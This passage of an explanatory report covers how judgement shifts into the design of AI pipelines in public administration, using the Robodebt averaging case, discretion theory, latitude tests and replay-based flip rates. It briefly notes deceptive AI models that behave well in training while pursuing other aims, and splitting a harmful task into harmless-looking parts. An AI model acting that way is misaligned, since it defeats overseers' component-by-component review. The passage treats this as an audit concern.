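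A component that an office calls its duplicate detector may be a model that could also draft a legal opinion, and a paragraph of instructions may be what limits it to finding duplicates. Its scope now depends largely on the wording of that paragraph, rather than on the narrowness of the machine as in the 2019 picture.

### Where the judgement can go

Lawyers and political scientists studied how automation moves judgement away from individual officials long before language models existed. Bovens and Zouridis, drawing on Dutch student grants and traffic fines, identified system designers as the new key actors. In their account, officials first handled each case themselves, then typed cases into a screen, and finally had almost no part in the decisions that systems issued. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron argued that programmers often change policy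 when they translate it into code, so an agency can end up with new rules that it never announced or opened to public comment. Citron's main example was Colorado's public benefits system, into which programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules.

Judgement most obviously moves into the rules and prompts. *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026), a comparative study of several legal systems, calls this the anticipation of discretion, meaning that someone now makes in advance, for all cases, the choice that officials used to make at the end of each one. The study's example is a hospital waiting list, where the designers must decide how much each factor counts. In an invented case, one patient has a severity score of 8 and has waited two months, while a second has a score of 5 and has waited six. If a point of severity counts the same as a month of waiting,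 the totals are 10 and 11, and the second patient goes first. If severity counts double, the totals are 18 and 16, and the order reverses. The program only adds up the points, so whoever set the weights decided which patient goes first, without knowing about either of them.

In the housing-benefit office, the designers might resolve uncertainty about similar payslips by programming the duplicate detector to delete one of any two that show the same employer and amount and are dated no more than seven days apart. The detector then has nothing left to decide, because the designers decided what counts as a repeat when they chose the seven-day limit. But somebody who earns the same wage every week will lose payslips under this rule and appear poorer than they are. The office will then pay them too much and may later demand the money back.

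It can also go into the choice of how to divide the work. Suppose an applicant's payslip includes a large overtime payment, and a letter from the employer explains that the overtime has ended. One officer reading the whole file would connect the two. In the pipeline, the income calculator sees the payslip and the summariser sees the letter, and nobody has given either of them the task of connecting the documents. The designers who separated "income" from "circumstances" settled how the office treats such cases, very likely without thinking of any. (An agent that splits the task for itself makes a choice of this kind in every case.)

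Choosing an objective has the same effect. Ferrari Zumbini imagines a town that hires a company to optimise its bus routes. The program could shorten journeys, cut costs or cover more of the area, and a plan that improves the network might move one neighbourhood's stop by 900 metres. If the company delivers a single plan, a technician has decided how to weigh these goals, perhaps without noticing. Ferrari Zumbini suggests asking for several plans with different weightings, so that officials can choose. This is close to Drexler's menu of options and has the same weakness, because whoever draws up the menu decides what to leave off.

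The information passed between two steps may matter more than either step. A text extractor that reads a smudged figure as £412 could report that the figure is doubtful, but if the next component accepts only a number, that warning is lost. The income calculator then treats the guess as certain, and its result may be wrong even though its arithmetic is correct. Ought's work with film reviews went wrong in a similar way, because the judges reasoned sensibly from quotations that had lost their context.

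Ordinary words in a component's instructions can also require judgement. Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, gives the example of an inspector who must act on finding rotten fruit at a shop, and may close the shop, fine the owner or publicise the matter. The inspector clearly has to choose among these measures, but also has to decide which fruit is rotten, a word the law does not define. A component that only "flags rotten fruit" would therefore make a judgement that every later step depends on. Prompts contain many such words. The rule retriever in the housing office, for example, looks for "relevant" provisions. If a designer adds a check that each application is "complete", something has to determine whether four payslips out of five are enough, and an applicant whose form keeps being returned may miss a month's rent before anyone considers the merits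 of the application.

Someone who inspects each part separately can easily miss these choices. A post about the Alignment Research Center's research makes the same point about deceptive AI models, which behave well in training while pursuing other aims. Clearing such a model one neuron at a time, on the grounds that no single neuron can deceive, would be useless because deception "lives in how the components interact". People can likewise divide a harmful task into parts that each look harmless.

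### Averaging income in the Robodebt scheme

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a clear real example of a judgement that looked like arithmetic. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover overpaid welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the inquiry by the financial regulator APRA. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that it raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. A government statement, the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

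The scheme compared the income people reported to the welfare agency with the income their employers reported to the tax office. When the two differed, the agency asked the person to explain. If the person did not supply information that the agency accepted, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights it covered, recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and billed the person for the difference.

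For example, a hypothetical student earns $1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then stops work, enrols on a course and claims a benefit for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. The employer reports $13,000 for the year as a whole. In this simplified example, a claimant can earn $150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that.

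| Per fortnight | While working | While on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $1,000 | $0 |
| Income after averaging | $500 | $500 |
| Correct deduction from benefit | No benefit claimed | $0 |
| Deduction after averaging | No benefit claimed | 0.5 × (500 − 150) = $175 |

Over 13 fortnights, the system calculates an overpayment of $2,275, and a possible 10% penalty brings the demand to $2,502.50, although the student owes nothing. Averaging would have been accurate for somebody who earned the same amount every fortnight, and the scheme in effect assumed that everyone did. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, notes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that such steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. Averaging affects students particularly badly because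 the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

The division by 26 was correct, and an auditor who checked that step against its specification would have passed it. The error was in the assumption behind it. Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's entitlement depended on income in particular fortnights, so to claim a debt, the agency had to establish that the person had received too much in a given fortnight. The lawyer Townsend told LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, that nobody can do that by averaging an annual figure. Whoever put averaging into the process had made two judgements that don't appear in the formula. They had decided that a yearly total is enough to prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight, which is a legal question about evidence, and that the recipient should bear the consequences when the evidence ran out.

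The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, concluded that averaging was neither accurate nor compliant with the Act. Commissioner Catherine Holmes, in a preface that appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), called it "patently unreliable" when used without other evidence. According to passages of the commission's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, agency staff had previously averaged incomes only rarely and in limited circumstances, often after the recipient agreed that the result reflected their real income. Under the new scheme, averaging applied automatically unless someone provided acceptable information against it. The planners expected most cases to go through without the compliance officers who used to handle them, and the predicted savings depended on this.

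Officers no longer judged whether an average fairly represented each person's year. Instead, one answer, decided in advance, applied to everybody, and it was wrong for a great many of them.

Like the Australian formula, the universal credit formula that harmed Danielle Johnson dealt badly with uneven pay, but it followed the regulations, while the Australian formula departed from what the Act required. An auditor who only compared each program with its specification would have found no fault in either.

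According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, a tribunal struck down the use of averaging in many individual appeals, yet the scheme continued. This is a weakness of moving judgement into design. An appeal can correct one officer's mistake, which affects only that officer's cases, but a mistake in a formula reaches the tribunal as separate cases, and the agency can settle or lose each one without changing the formula. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

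Several of the 57 recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) apply to the design stage. Proposals for new policies should state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice about this. The agencies should record the basis for their assumptions. The government should publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them, and should take legal advice on its data exchanges "end-to-end". The recommendation for end-to-end advice is the most useful for pipelines, because examining any single part of Robodebt would not have revealed what was wrong with the whole scheme.

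In February 2023, the agencies told the Commonwealth Ombudsman about a problem with another calculation, "income apportionment". This method was separate from averaging, and the agencies had used it to calculate benefits before the law changed in December 2020. *Lessons in lawfulness* (Anderson, 2023) reports the ombudsman's investigation into whether it was lawful.

### When each view is right

Splitting a task removes judgement if the original task had one right result for each set of facts and the steps reproduce that result exactly. The shuffle problem meets both conditions, and so does comparing an agreed income with a fixed threshold, even if a designer divides the comparison into ten operations. The conditions are strict because the meaning of every word in every instruction has to be settled for the cases that arise, and each step has to pass on whatever later steps need.

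Small gaps also add up across steps. If each of seven steps leaves a real choice in one file out of twenty, independently of the other steps, then about 30% of files (1 − 0.95⁷) will involve at least one choice. In an office with 10,000 applications a year, that is roughly 3,000 applications. Many of the choices may not affect anybody, but an organisation that describes each step as 95% mechanical could badly underestimate how many files involve judgement.

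If the law sets a standard instead of a rule, splitting a task can only move the judgement to another step. *The Model of Rules* (1967), by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, makes a useful distinction here between weak and strong senses of discretion. A sergeant ordered to take the five most experienced men on patrol has discretion in the weak sense. Experience has no agreed measure, so the sergeant has to use judgement, but the order is still binding and the sergeant can choose wrongly. If the order is to take any five men, the sergeant has discretion in the strong sense, because the order sets no standard for choosing among them.

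A summariser told to keep the "relevant" facts is like the sergeant who must find the most experienced men. Competent people may disagree about which borderline facts are relevant, and that is enough to classify the component as having a choice. But a summary that drops the only evidence of an applicant's disability still fails to meet the standard, and the summariser's operator cannot defend it by saying that relevance is a matter of opinion.

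The distinction also applies to designers. Judgement that moves from an officer to a designer remains subject to the same law, so the designer usually has only weak discretion, even though no rule dictates how to convert a standard into weights and thresholds. The Australian officials controlled the formula in practice, but the Act had already determined what it was supposed to establish.

Dworkin also noted another weak sense of discretion, in which an official has discretion because nobody else can review the decision. Splitting a task can create this kind of discretion by accident. If no later component checks the original payslip, the text extractor's reading of it is final.

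Moving judgement into design can be an improvement. A published weighting treats like cases alike, and the people it affects can argue about it once, in public, which they can't do with the private habits of forty officers. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) draws a similar lesson from American administrative law, which lets Congress delegate powers to an agency if Congress supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide their use. Caputo would allow comparable delegations to AI systems for limited purposes, with clear guidance and a duty to give reasons. Because an intelligible principle is a standard, an agency or AI system that follows one still has to exercise judgement. The argument therefore supports delegating judgement under supervision, but doesn't show that judgement has been eliminated.

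The improvement also depends on whether the law allows anyone to decide in advance. Ferrari Zumbini explains that English courts may find that a public body has unlawfully "fettered" its discretion if it applies a rigid rule where Parliament wanted it to consider each case. A chain of completely fixed steps would be legally defective for such a task.

For the pipelines that organisations are now building, the view that judgement moves is probably right more often. Where a rule fixes the result and someone can write it down, ordinary code is cheaper and more reliable than a language model. Using a model for a step is therefore some evidence that nobody managed to write the rule. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some tasks have one right answer but are hard to put into rules. Reading a handwritten "7" is one such task, and a model that misreads it has made a mistake rather than a decision.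 Deciding whether a payslip is "relevant" requires judgement, even if the same model does both tasks.

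## Testing whether a component has a choice

A component has a choice if its instruction, applied to the facts it receives, permits more than one output. An auditor can test for this in five steps:

1. Name the outcome and the person it affects.
2. List every component, including prompts, default settings and people.
3. Write down the instruction that each component actually receives.
4. Ask whether that instruction and the facts fix one output.
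5. Check the answer by experiment.

The first step looks like a formality, but it determines which differences count later. In the housing-benefit office, the outcome is whether a tenant gets help with the rent. Two summaries that differ only in word order are the same for this purpose. If only one of them mentions that the tenant's working hours are about to fall, they are materially different, because a later component could use that fact. (Whether it would change the result needs a separate measurement.)

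### Listing components and instructions

The office's inventory might begin like this, with invented instructions:

| Component | Actual instruction | Does it fix one output? |
|---|---|---|
| Text extractor | Return the pay shown on each payslip as a number | Yes, unless the figure is illegible |
| Duplicate detector | Remove repeated records | Only if the records match exactly |
| Summariser | Give the relevant facts in up to 200 words | No |
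| Rule retriever | Return the five most relevant provisions | No |
| Income calculator | Work out monthly income and compare it with £1,200 | Yes, for steady monthly pay |
| Recommender | Apply the provisions and propose a grant or refusal | Depends on the provisions |
| Caseworker | Approve the proposal if it is satisfactory | No |

The inventory should also list the settings behind these instructions, such as the limit of five provisions and the choice of language model, because somebody picked each of them.

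Rules that sit in settings and screens are easy to miss. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026), an AI agent moved 12 features of a shopping-mall management system from an obsolete programming language to a modern one. The old program already determined what the new one should do. Alves, who maintains the old system, catalogued 331 instructions in it, made up of 160 business rules and 171 database operations. The new versions reproduced 70% of them, from 92% for the simplest features to 47% for the most complex. The agent mostly kept rules that were explicit in the old code. It tended to drop implicit ones, such as a filter on one screen that hid invalid brands and a ban on deleting certain codes, which depended on a setting loaded at start-up.

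The task was to reproduce the old behaviour, so these failures were errors, not permitted choices. The study covers one company's software and one attempt per feature by an early 2026 model, so the 70% is a poor guide to what current agents can do. Its lesson about where rules are easily overlooked is more durable, and an auditor who copied instructions only from the prompts would miss the same kind of rule.

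An auditor needs to see a component's instructions as well as its official description. The UK Home Office has tested a language model that summarises interviews with asylum seekers. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Norris (2026) described it as an aid that cannot be used to decide a claim. That describes the tool's place in the process, but an auditor would also need to know which parts of an interview the summary has to keep. The prompts would help, but the Open Rights Group, a British campaign group, reports that the Home Office refused a freedom-of-information request for them.

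Even with full access, an auditor should check what reaches the component when it runs. Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych (2026), in *Measuring What a Specification Determines*, gave language models a long written specification for converting database code. In an early experiment, a faulty setup withheld the rules on error codes from the models, yet the specification still seemed to settle 97% of the choices about those codes.

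### What it means to fix the output

Grynets and colleagues also state the choice test exactly. Suppose S is an instruction and δ is some point that it might settle. A build M conforms to S if it breaks none of its rules, and M(δ) is the way that M resolves the point. The instruction determines the point if

M(δ) = M′(δ) for every pair of builds M and M′ that conform to S.

Finding two builds that both conform to the instruction but differ therefore proves that the instruction leaves a choice, but agreement among any number of builds can't prove that it doesn't. Latitude is the share of cases in which a differing pair of conforming builds exists and the difference is material.

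Under the definition, a component has latitude whenever a different output would also have complied, even if its output never varies. People often test a component by running it several times and seeing whether the output changes, but this can miss latitude. An engineer can set a language model to give (nearly) the same output every time, in which case it makes the same choice for everybody. For example, a summariser might always leave out letters from employers, although nothing in "give the relevant facts" requires the omission.

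*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) shows that repeated runs can be badly misleading, because they can agree even when a task is underspecified. One of its programming tasks asked for the maximum value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number of any kind on every attempt, but the person who set the task had wanted the largest whole number. The paper also reports results on versions of such tasks that other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. For 50% to 73% of these, depending on the model and the type of flaw, ten attempts produced ten programs that behaved identically in the tests.

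Ten matching runs are weak evidence that no other reading is possible. If another reading has probability ε of appearing on each run, the chance of missing it in all ten is (1 − ε)¹⁰, which drops to 5% only when ε is about 0.26. Ten identical outputs are therefore compatible with another reading that the model would produce one time in five. Ruling out a reading with a 1% probability at the same 5% level takes about 300 runs, and even then the test covers only the readings that this particular model might produce.

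Ordinary code can hide a choice in the same way. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) reports that a mobile-network standard has no rule for a message that names an inactive session. One program built to the standard closes a single session when it receives such a message, and another disconnects the device. Each program always responds the same way, and the standard rules out neither response. The programmers had a choice, though they may not have noticed it. When a component is code, the auditor should therefore test the specification the programmer received as well as the finished program.

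The opposite mistake is to worry about harmless variation, such as the wording of a covering letter. A component's output may vary randomly without the component having any latitude that matters. Grynets and colleagues compared 75 pieces of converted code. In roughly 20 of them, the only reason the versions differed on one measure was that the models had invented different types for internal variables, a detail no specification could reasonably have settled.

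### Running the experiment

The basic experiment is to give several builders the same instruction and files, and keep them from consulting one another. The builders can be programmers, caseworkers or language models.

American researchers tried this with 52 programmers and the speed limit. According to an article from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, a sensor recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute, and each programmer wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets. Robohub reports that the number of tickets varied even though all the programmers had the exact speeds and limits. They had to decide things the law didn't specify, such as whether to punish every violation or tolerate small ones. Comparing an income with a threshold is much the same task as comparing a speed with a limit, so the income calculator may involve similar choices.

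For each file where the outputs differ materially, a reviewer checks every output against the instruction and the facts. The reviewer sets aside as an error any output that breaks the instruction, say by stating the wrong rent, and compares the rest. If two compliant outputs still differ, the instruction leaves the component latitude. A better model may get rid of errors but not latitude, which needs a tighter instruction or a person with the authority to choose.

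*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) reports a large test in which both kinds of disagreement appear. Five OpenAI models answered requests that forced them to trade one value against another, and three judge models checked the answers against the rulebook that OpenAI publishes for its models. When the five models disagreed strongly, all five answers passed in 17.9% of cases. In one example, a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence. Every model declined to explain how to make a gun, but some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered nothing. The rulebook permitted both responses. In the other 82.1% of strong disagreements, the judges found at least one answer non-compliant or unclear, so most involved a possible error.

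The judges were a weak point, however. Any two agreed on only about 70% of answers, and overall agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect). When reviewers can't agree on whether an output complies, the instruction may be at fault. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which five models judged conversations against 56 rules adapted from the principles Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. On the five most disputed rules, telling all the models to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading the rule narrowly, generally reduced the disagreement, though some methods worked much better than others. An office could agree on a reading with its reviewers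 and then write that reading into the component's prompt.

Human readers offer another check. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared the labels that 13 models and several people gave to the same texts. In the studies where people were fairly consistent, the models agreed with a given person about 89% of the time on texts that two other people had labelled alike, but only 66% of the time on texts that those two had labelled differently. Disagreement on a file is therefore more likely to be latitude if experienced caseworkers also disagree about it, and more likely to be error if they find it easy. The reference answer may also be faulty, a possibility *Doc2CI* (2026) raises in a study of models that write software configuration files. Reviewers should be able to record that too, instead of having to classify every case as latitude or error.

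### Two hundred housing-benefit files

Suppose the office draws 200 past files at random and has three language models from different developers summarise each one with the summariser's exact instruction. Two experienced caseworkers read every full file and compare the summaries. In 170 files, the three summaries agree on every material point.

In the other 30, the three summaries don't agree. In 6 of these, the reviewers set aside one summary for breaking the instruction, and the other two agree. In the remaining 24, at least two summaries follow the instruction and still differ materially. For instance, one may report that a lodger has moved out, while another describes the tenant's health instead.

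| Result | Files | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| No material difference | 170 | 85% |
| Difference due to an error | 6 | 3% |
| Difference between compliant summaries | 24 | 12% |

The summariser's measured latitude is 24 ÷ 200, or 12%, and sampling error alone leaves a range of about 8% to 17%. Reporting the full 15% as "inconsistency" would combine two problems that have different solutions. Across 10,000 applications a year, 12% would be 1,200 files in which the model decided something its instruction had left open.

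The income calculator would do much better on the same test. If an applicant earns the same salary every month, independently written calculators should all produce the same figure, and any that don't are wrong. But suppose an applicant's last three payslips show £800, £1,000 and £1,500. The average is £1,100, which is below the £1,200 threshold, but the latest month is well above it. Either figure satisfies an instruction to "work out monthly income", so the programmer has to choose. If the regulations define monthly income as a three-month average, the programmer has no such choice, and a calculator that uses the latest month is wrong.

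For the duplicate detector, the overall percentage can be misleading. If 15 of the 200 files contain near-duplicate payslips, and compliant detectors give different results for 9 of those files, latitude is only 4.5% over the whole sample, which makes the step look almost clerical. Among files with near-duplicates, it is 60%. The office should report both figures. As with the Californian well permits, the choice arises only in cases that somebody can identify in advance, so the office could send those files to a person or write a rule for them.

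### Evidence from real summaries and searches

A request for a short summary can leave a model to choose which evidence to keep. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 300 sections of quarterly reports and 297 transcripts of investor calls, all from large American companies. Given the same source and length limit, different models kept different evidence. The researchers also split each source into single facts and labelled them as headlines, boilerplate or context, which meant the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret a headline. Context made up 25% of the facts in the quarterly reports but only 9% of those in their summaries. The loss was smaller for the investor calls, which were shorter. A summary can omit caveats without stating anything false, so a reviewer who checks only for accuracy would pass it.

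The closest evidence from public services is Rickman (2025), *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*. Rickman took descriptions of 617 older people's needs from a London council's care records and made a second version of each with only the gender changed. Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings, which gave 29,616 summaries.

Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on any measure, but Google's Gemma did. Gemma used terms for physical health 15,065 times in summaries about men and 14,391 times in summaries about women, and the word "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned "subsequent health complications". To check whether the models had invented the extra illnesses, Rickman searched for 54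 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a summary contained a term that the record did not. The gap therefore came mainly from details that Gemma left out of the summaries about women.

Any single pair might differ by chance, because the models' output varies from run to run. The overall pattern is less likely to be due to chance, because Rickman found similar results in a separate set of about 400 artificial case notes. However, the records were all under 500 words, and Rickman did not measure whether anybody received different care. Newer models have since replaced both of those tested.

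The finding makes it harder to separate errors from latitude. A reviewer who saw only the woman's summary might reasonably accept it, because "health complications" is true and the prompt asked for a short text. The pattern is unacceptable because the model condensed women's needs more heavily than men's, and no proper reading of the task allows gender to decide how much to condense. Reviewing one file at a time would not reveal this, so a test for latitude should include paired files that differ only in a fact that should not matter. A later article, *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, concludes from the contrast between Gemma and Llama 3 that choosing a model is "itself a clinical decision". That choice should at least be listed in the inventory.

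The Home Office's trial of its asylum summariser provides limited evidence about the tool's latitude. The tool condenses interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the officials who decide claims. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), specialists checked every summary before use and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or lacked information. Officials with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group. But of the 26 who answered a survey, only 42% thought the summaries contained the right amount of information.

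The 9% is an error rate as judged by the specialists, although "missing information" could include some omissions that are open to dispute. Nobody reported giving the same transcript to two summarisers, so we can't tell from the trial how often two acceptable summaries would have differed. The survey answer is a hint that the instruction didn't settle how much to include, but it comes from few people. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) also raises the question of how the faulty summaries were distributed by nationality and language. The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test every group.

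A companion tool searched the department's notes on conditions in different countries, much as the rule retriever searches regulations. Users said that it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries, but they could judge only what the search returned. To find out whether it left out a relevant note, someone would have to search the full collection separately and compare the results.

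### When builders share the same habits

The experiment works best when the builders are independent, and language models often aren't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so choosing better ones may not help. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions. Some of the models may have seen answers in their training data, which could affect the figures, but using different suppliers doesn't guarantee independence. If all three models in the housing office treat letters from employers as unimportant, the test will show no difference, even though the instruction leaves that point open.

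To control for this, Grynets and colleagues suggest also running the builders without the instruction. Their three models agreed on 83.8% of the choices in the database code when they had the full specification, and on 83.1% when they had none. The specification raised the share of code that loaded without errors from 60% to 88%, but it explains little of the agreement, most of which must have come from conventions the models already shared. The control needs repeating, because in identical reruns on a smaller sample the measured effect of the specification varied by a median of 14.4 percentage points.

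Agreement can also hide errors. After one revision of the specification, the models agreed more often because they failed to apply the same rule. So the housing office's 170 files with matching summaries need checking too, or at least a sample of them.

Adding a caseworker to the panel also helps, since people and models probably share fewer habits. A more direct method is to show a builder the existing output and ask for the most different one that still obeys the instruction. One compliant alternative proves that the component had a choice, so there is no need to wait for one to turn up by accident. Some of the alternatives will be far-fetched, and the reviewers should reject any that a competent caseworker would not accept. Because shared habits can keep the ordinary test from finding alternatives, its 12% is better read as a likely minimum than as the summariser's full latitude.

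### When reviewers miss an omission

Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than false statements, because there is no statement to check against the file. In the code-migration study, 94 of the agent's 100 failures were omissions, and 6 were things it had done badly. One new routine saved a purchase request correctly but never sent the email asking a manager to approve it. Someone who read only the new code could easily have missed the omission.

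Using a model as the reviewer doesn't solve this. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark for AI in court work, includes a summary of a judgment that a contract was void because one party lacked the capacity to make decisions. The summary stated the result correctly but left out the lower court's reasoning and the Supreme Court's answer to it. The human expert marked the summary unacceptable because the missing material was legally essential, but a small checking model accepted it.

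Reviewers do better with the whole source in front of them. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025), evaluators received the full court opinion along with nine summaries of it. They rated how well each summary covered the key facts and whether it favoured one side. Comparing summaries helps reviewers notice when one omits a fact that another includes. It won't reveal a fact that all nine leave out, so reviewers should list the material facts from the source before they read any summary.

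Alves and colleagues worked from a list of this kind. A second engineer, who had taken no part in the migration, reviewed the same 160 business rules and agreed with Alves on 149 (kappa 0.84). That kappa is twice the one for the judge models that applied OpenAI's broad principles. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but it makes sense that people agree more easily on whether a listed item is present than on whether a whole text is good enough.

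The person whose case is being summarized may be the best judge of what the summary has left out, but often has no chance to read it. EIN, an information service on immigration law, reports on a legal opinion about the Home Office tools. According to the opinion, asylum seekers do not receive the output and apparently are not told that officials will use AI. The housing-benefit office could avoid this by sending each applicant the summary and asking whether anything important is missing.

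## Measuring whether the choice changes the outcome

The summariser's instruction left a material choice open in 12% of the files the housing-benefit office tested. Many of those choices may have made no difference to the applicant. If an applicant earns far less than the £1,200 threshold, the summary may lead to a grant whether or not it mentions a lodger.

The flip rate is the share of cases in which replacing a component's output with another permissible output changes the final outcome. An auditor can measure it by replaying finished cases:

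1. Restore everything the component received.
2. Replace its output with a different one that also complies with the instruction.
3. Run the rest of the pipeline to the end.
4. Compare the new outcome with the original.

The later components must keep the same instructions and settings but be able to respond to the new input. Holding their outputs constant would prevent the outcome from changing. The office should run the tests on copies of its records, so that no test sends a letter or stops a payment. The caseworker is harder to replay than the software, because someone who has seen a file before may remember the first answer. The auditor can give the altered file to a different caseworker, or end the test at the recommender's proposal and report this in the results.

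A component with no choice to make, such as the income calculator when pay is steady, has a flip rate of zero, even when a lot depends on its output.

### From latitude to the flip rate

The flip rate is the product of two quantities:

flip rate = latitude × chance that a permissible alternative changes the outcome

In its first test, the office found only 24 files with latitude, too few to estimate that chance. Suppose the office collects 200 such files and replays each with a different compliant summary. The recommender's proposal changes in 36 of them. The office then replays the same files with their original summaries, and the proposal changes in 6, because the recommender is a language model and doesn't always give the same answer. The difference is 30 files, or 15%. The summariser's flip rate is therefore 0.12 × 0.15 = 1.8%, or 180 of the 10,000 applicants each year. Sampling error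 in the two factors gives a range of roughly 1% to 3%.

The result depends on how the office picks the alternative summary. If a file has five compliant alternatives and one of them changes the outcome, a random pick will reveal this only a fifth of the time. Random picks are suitable for estimating how many applicants would get a different answer if the office changed its summariser. To find out whether another compliant summary could have changed a particular applicant's outcome, the auditor should search for one that does.

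The formula also assumes that immaterial differences never change an outcome. This is risky when the next component is a language model, which may respond to a summary's wording as well as its facts. The office should therefore replay some of the files in which all the summaries agreed, with the summary reworded but its content unchanged. If the proposal changes, the recommender has a fault, and improving the summariser will not fix it.

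### Separating the substitution from chance

The six files that changed with their original summaries show why replay needs a baseline. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failed runs of multi-agent AI systems, with the model's randomness setting at its minimum. When they reran the whole task, the same failure occurred 68% of the time. When they restored the recorded steps up to a chosen point and let the system continue, it occurred 81% of the time, so about one run in five still ended differently even though nobody had changed anything.

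*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) simulates the back office of an online shop, where agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. Another model reads a failed run, picks one step and proposes a different action. The researchers restore the situation just before that step, then let the agent continue five times with the new action and five times with its original action as a baseline. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

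Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models on 62 failures, raising the success rate by 51 percentage points, though none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. Restarting an agent at a random step with its own original action led to success 28% of the time. Without this baseline, researchers could have credited those recoveries to the repair. One proposed correction cut successes from three in five to none.

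Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes another way that chance can mislead. Rerunning one step also reruns every later step, so an early step with no effect on the outcome can seem to matter because a decisive later step ran again and gave a different result. In the housing office, altering the text extractor's output also produces a new summary, which may be what changes the result. To correct for this, Shah looks for the last step at which a rerun still detectably shifts the outcome. The office could also run a baseline from each component and subtract it, as it did for the summariser.

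The restored case must also match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always behaved alike, so comparing them only with each other would not have revealed a problem. But they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. The final scores were the same throughout, so this fault would not have distorted a flip rate. However, the experiment used a fixed script, and a language model might have reacted more strongly.

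Replay is simplest in a workflow, where the later steps stay in the same order. In a web-browsing experiment in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), removing one action sent an agent to a different part of the site within a step. The original and altered runs then chose the same next action only 28% of the time. An auditor can still compare how such runs end, but can't match them step by step.

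### Which applicants the choice affects

Like the duplicate detector's latitude, the summariser's flip rate may be much higher in one group than overall. Suppose 1,000 of the applicants have irregular incomes, and 140 of the 180 flips are among them:

| Applicants | Number | Flips | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular income | 1,000 | 140 | 14% |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 40 | about 0.4% |
| All | 10,000 | 180 | 1.8% |

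For someone with an irregular income, the summariser's choice changes the result about one time in seven, possibly because the recommender has no other information about whether the latest payslip is typical.

The office needs to compare a group's share of the flips with its share of the applicants. Here the group makes up 10% of applicants and 78% of flips. Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example in which the comparison removes an apparent pattern. In one collection of safety tests, 84.6% of the labelled test tasks delivered the attack on the AI agent through responses from online services, and 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived that way. Because the two shares are nearly equal, the 84.9% figure doesn't show that agents are especially vulnerable to attacks delivered through those responses.

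Real summarising steps also appear to do most of their harm in a few places. Long-running agents periodically replace their history with a summary to save space. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, examined 197 of these summaries from 82 runs. For each one, they restored the agent's situation and let it continue nine times with the summary and nine times with the full history. The summary lowered the success rate in 47 cases, but by more than 50 percentage points in only 11. Of the 47 harmful summaries, 27 came from runs that had succeeded anyway, so an audit of only the failed runs would have missed them.

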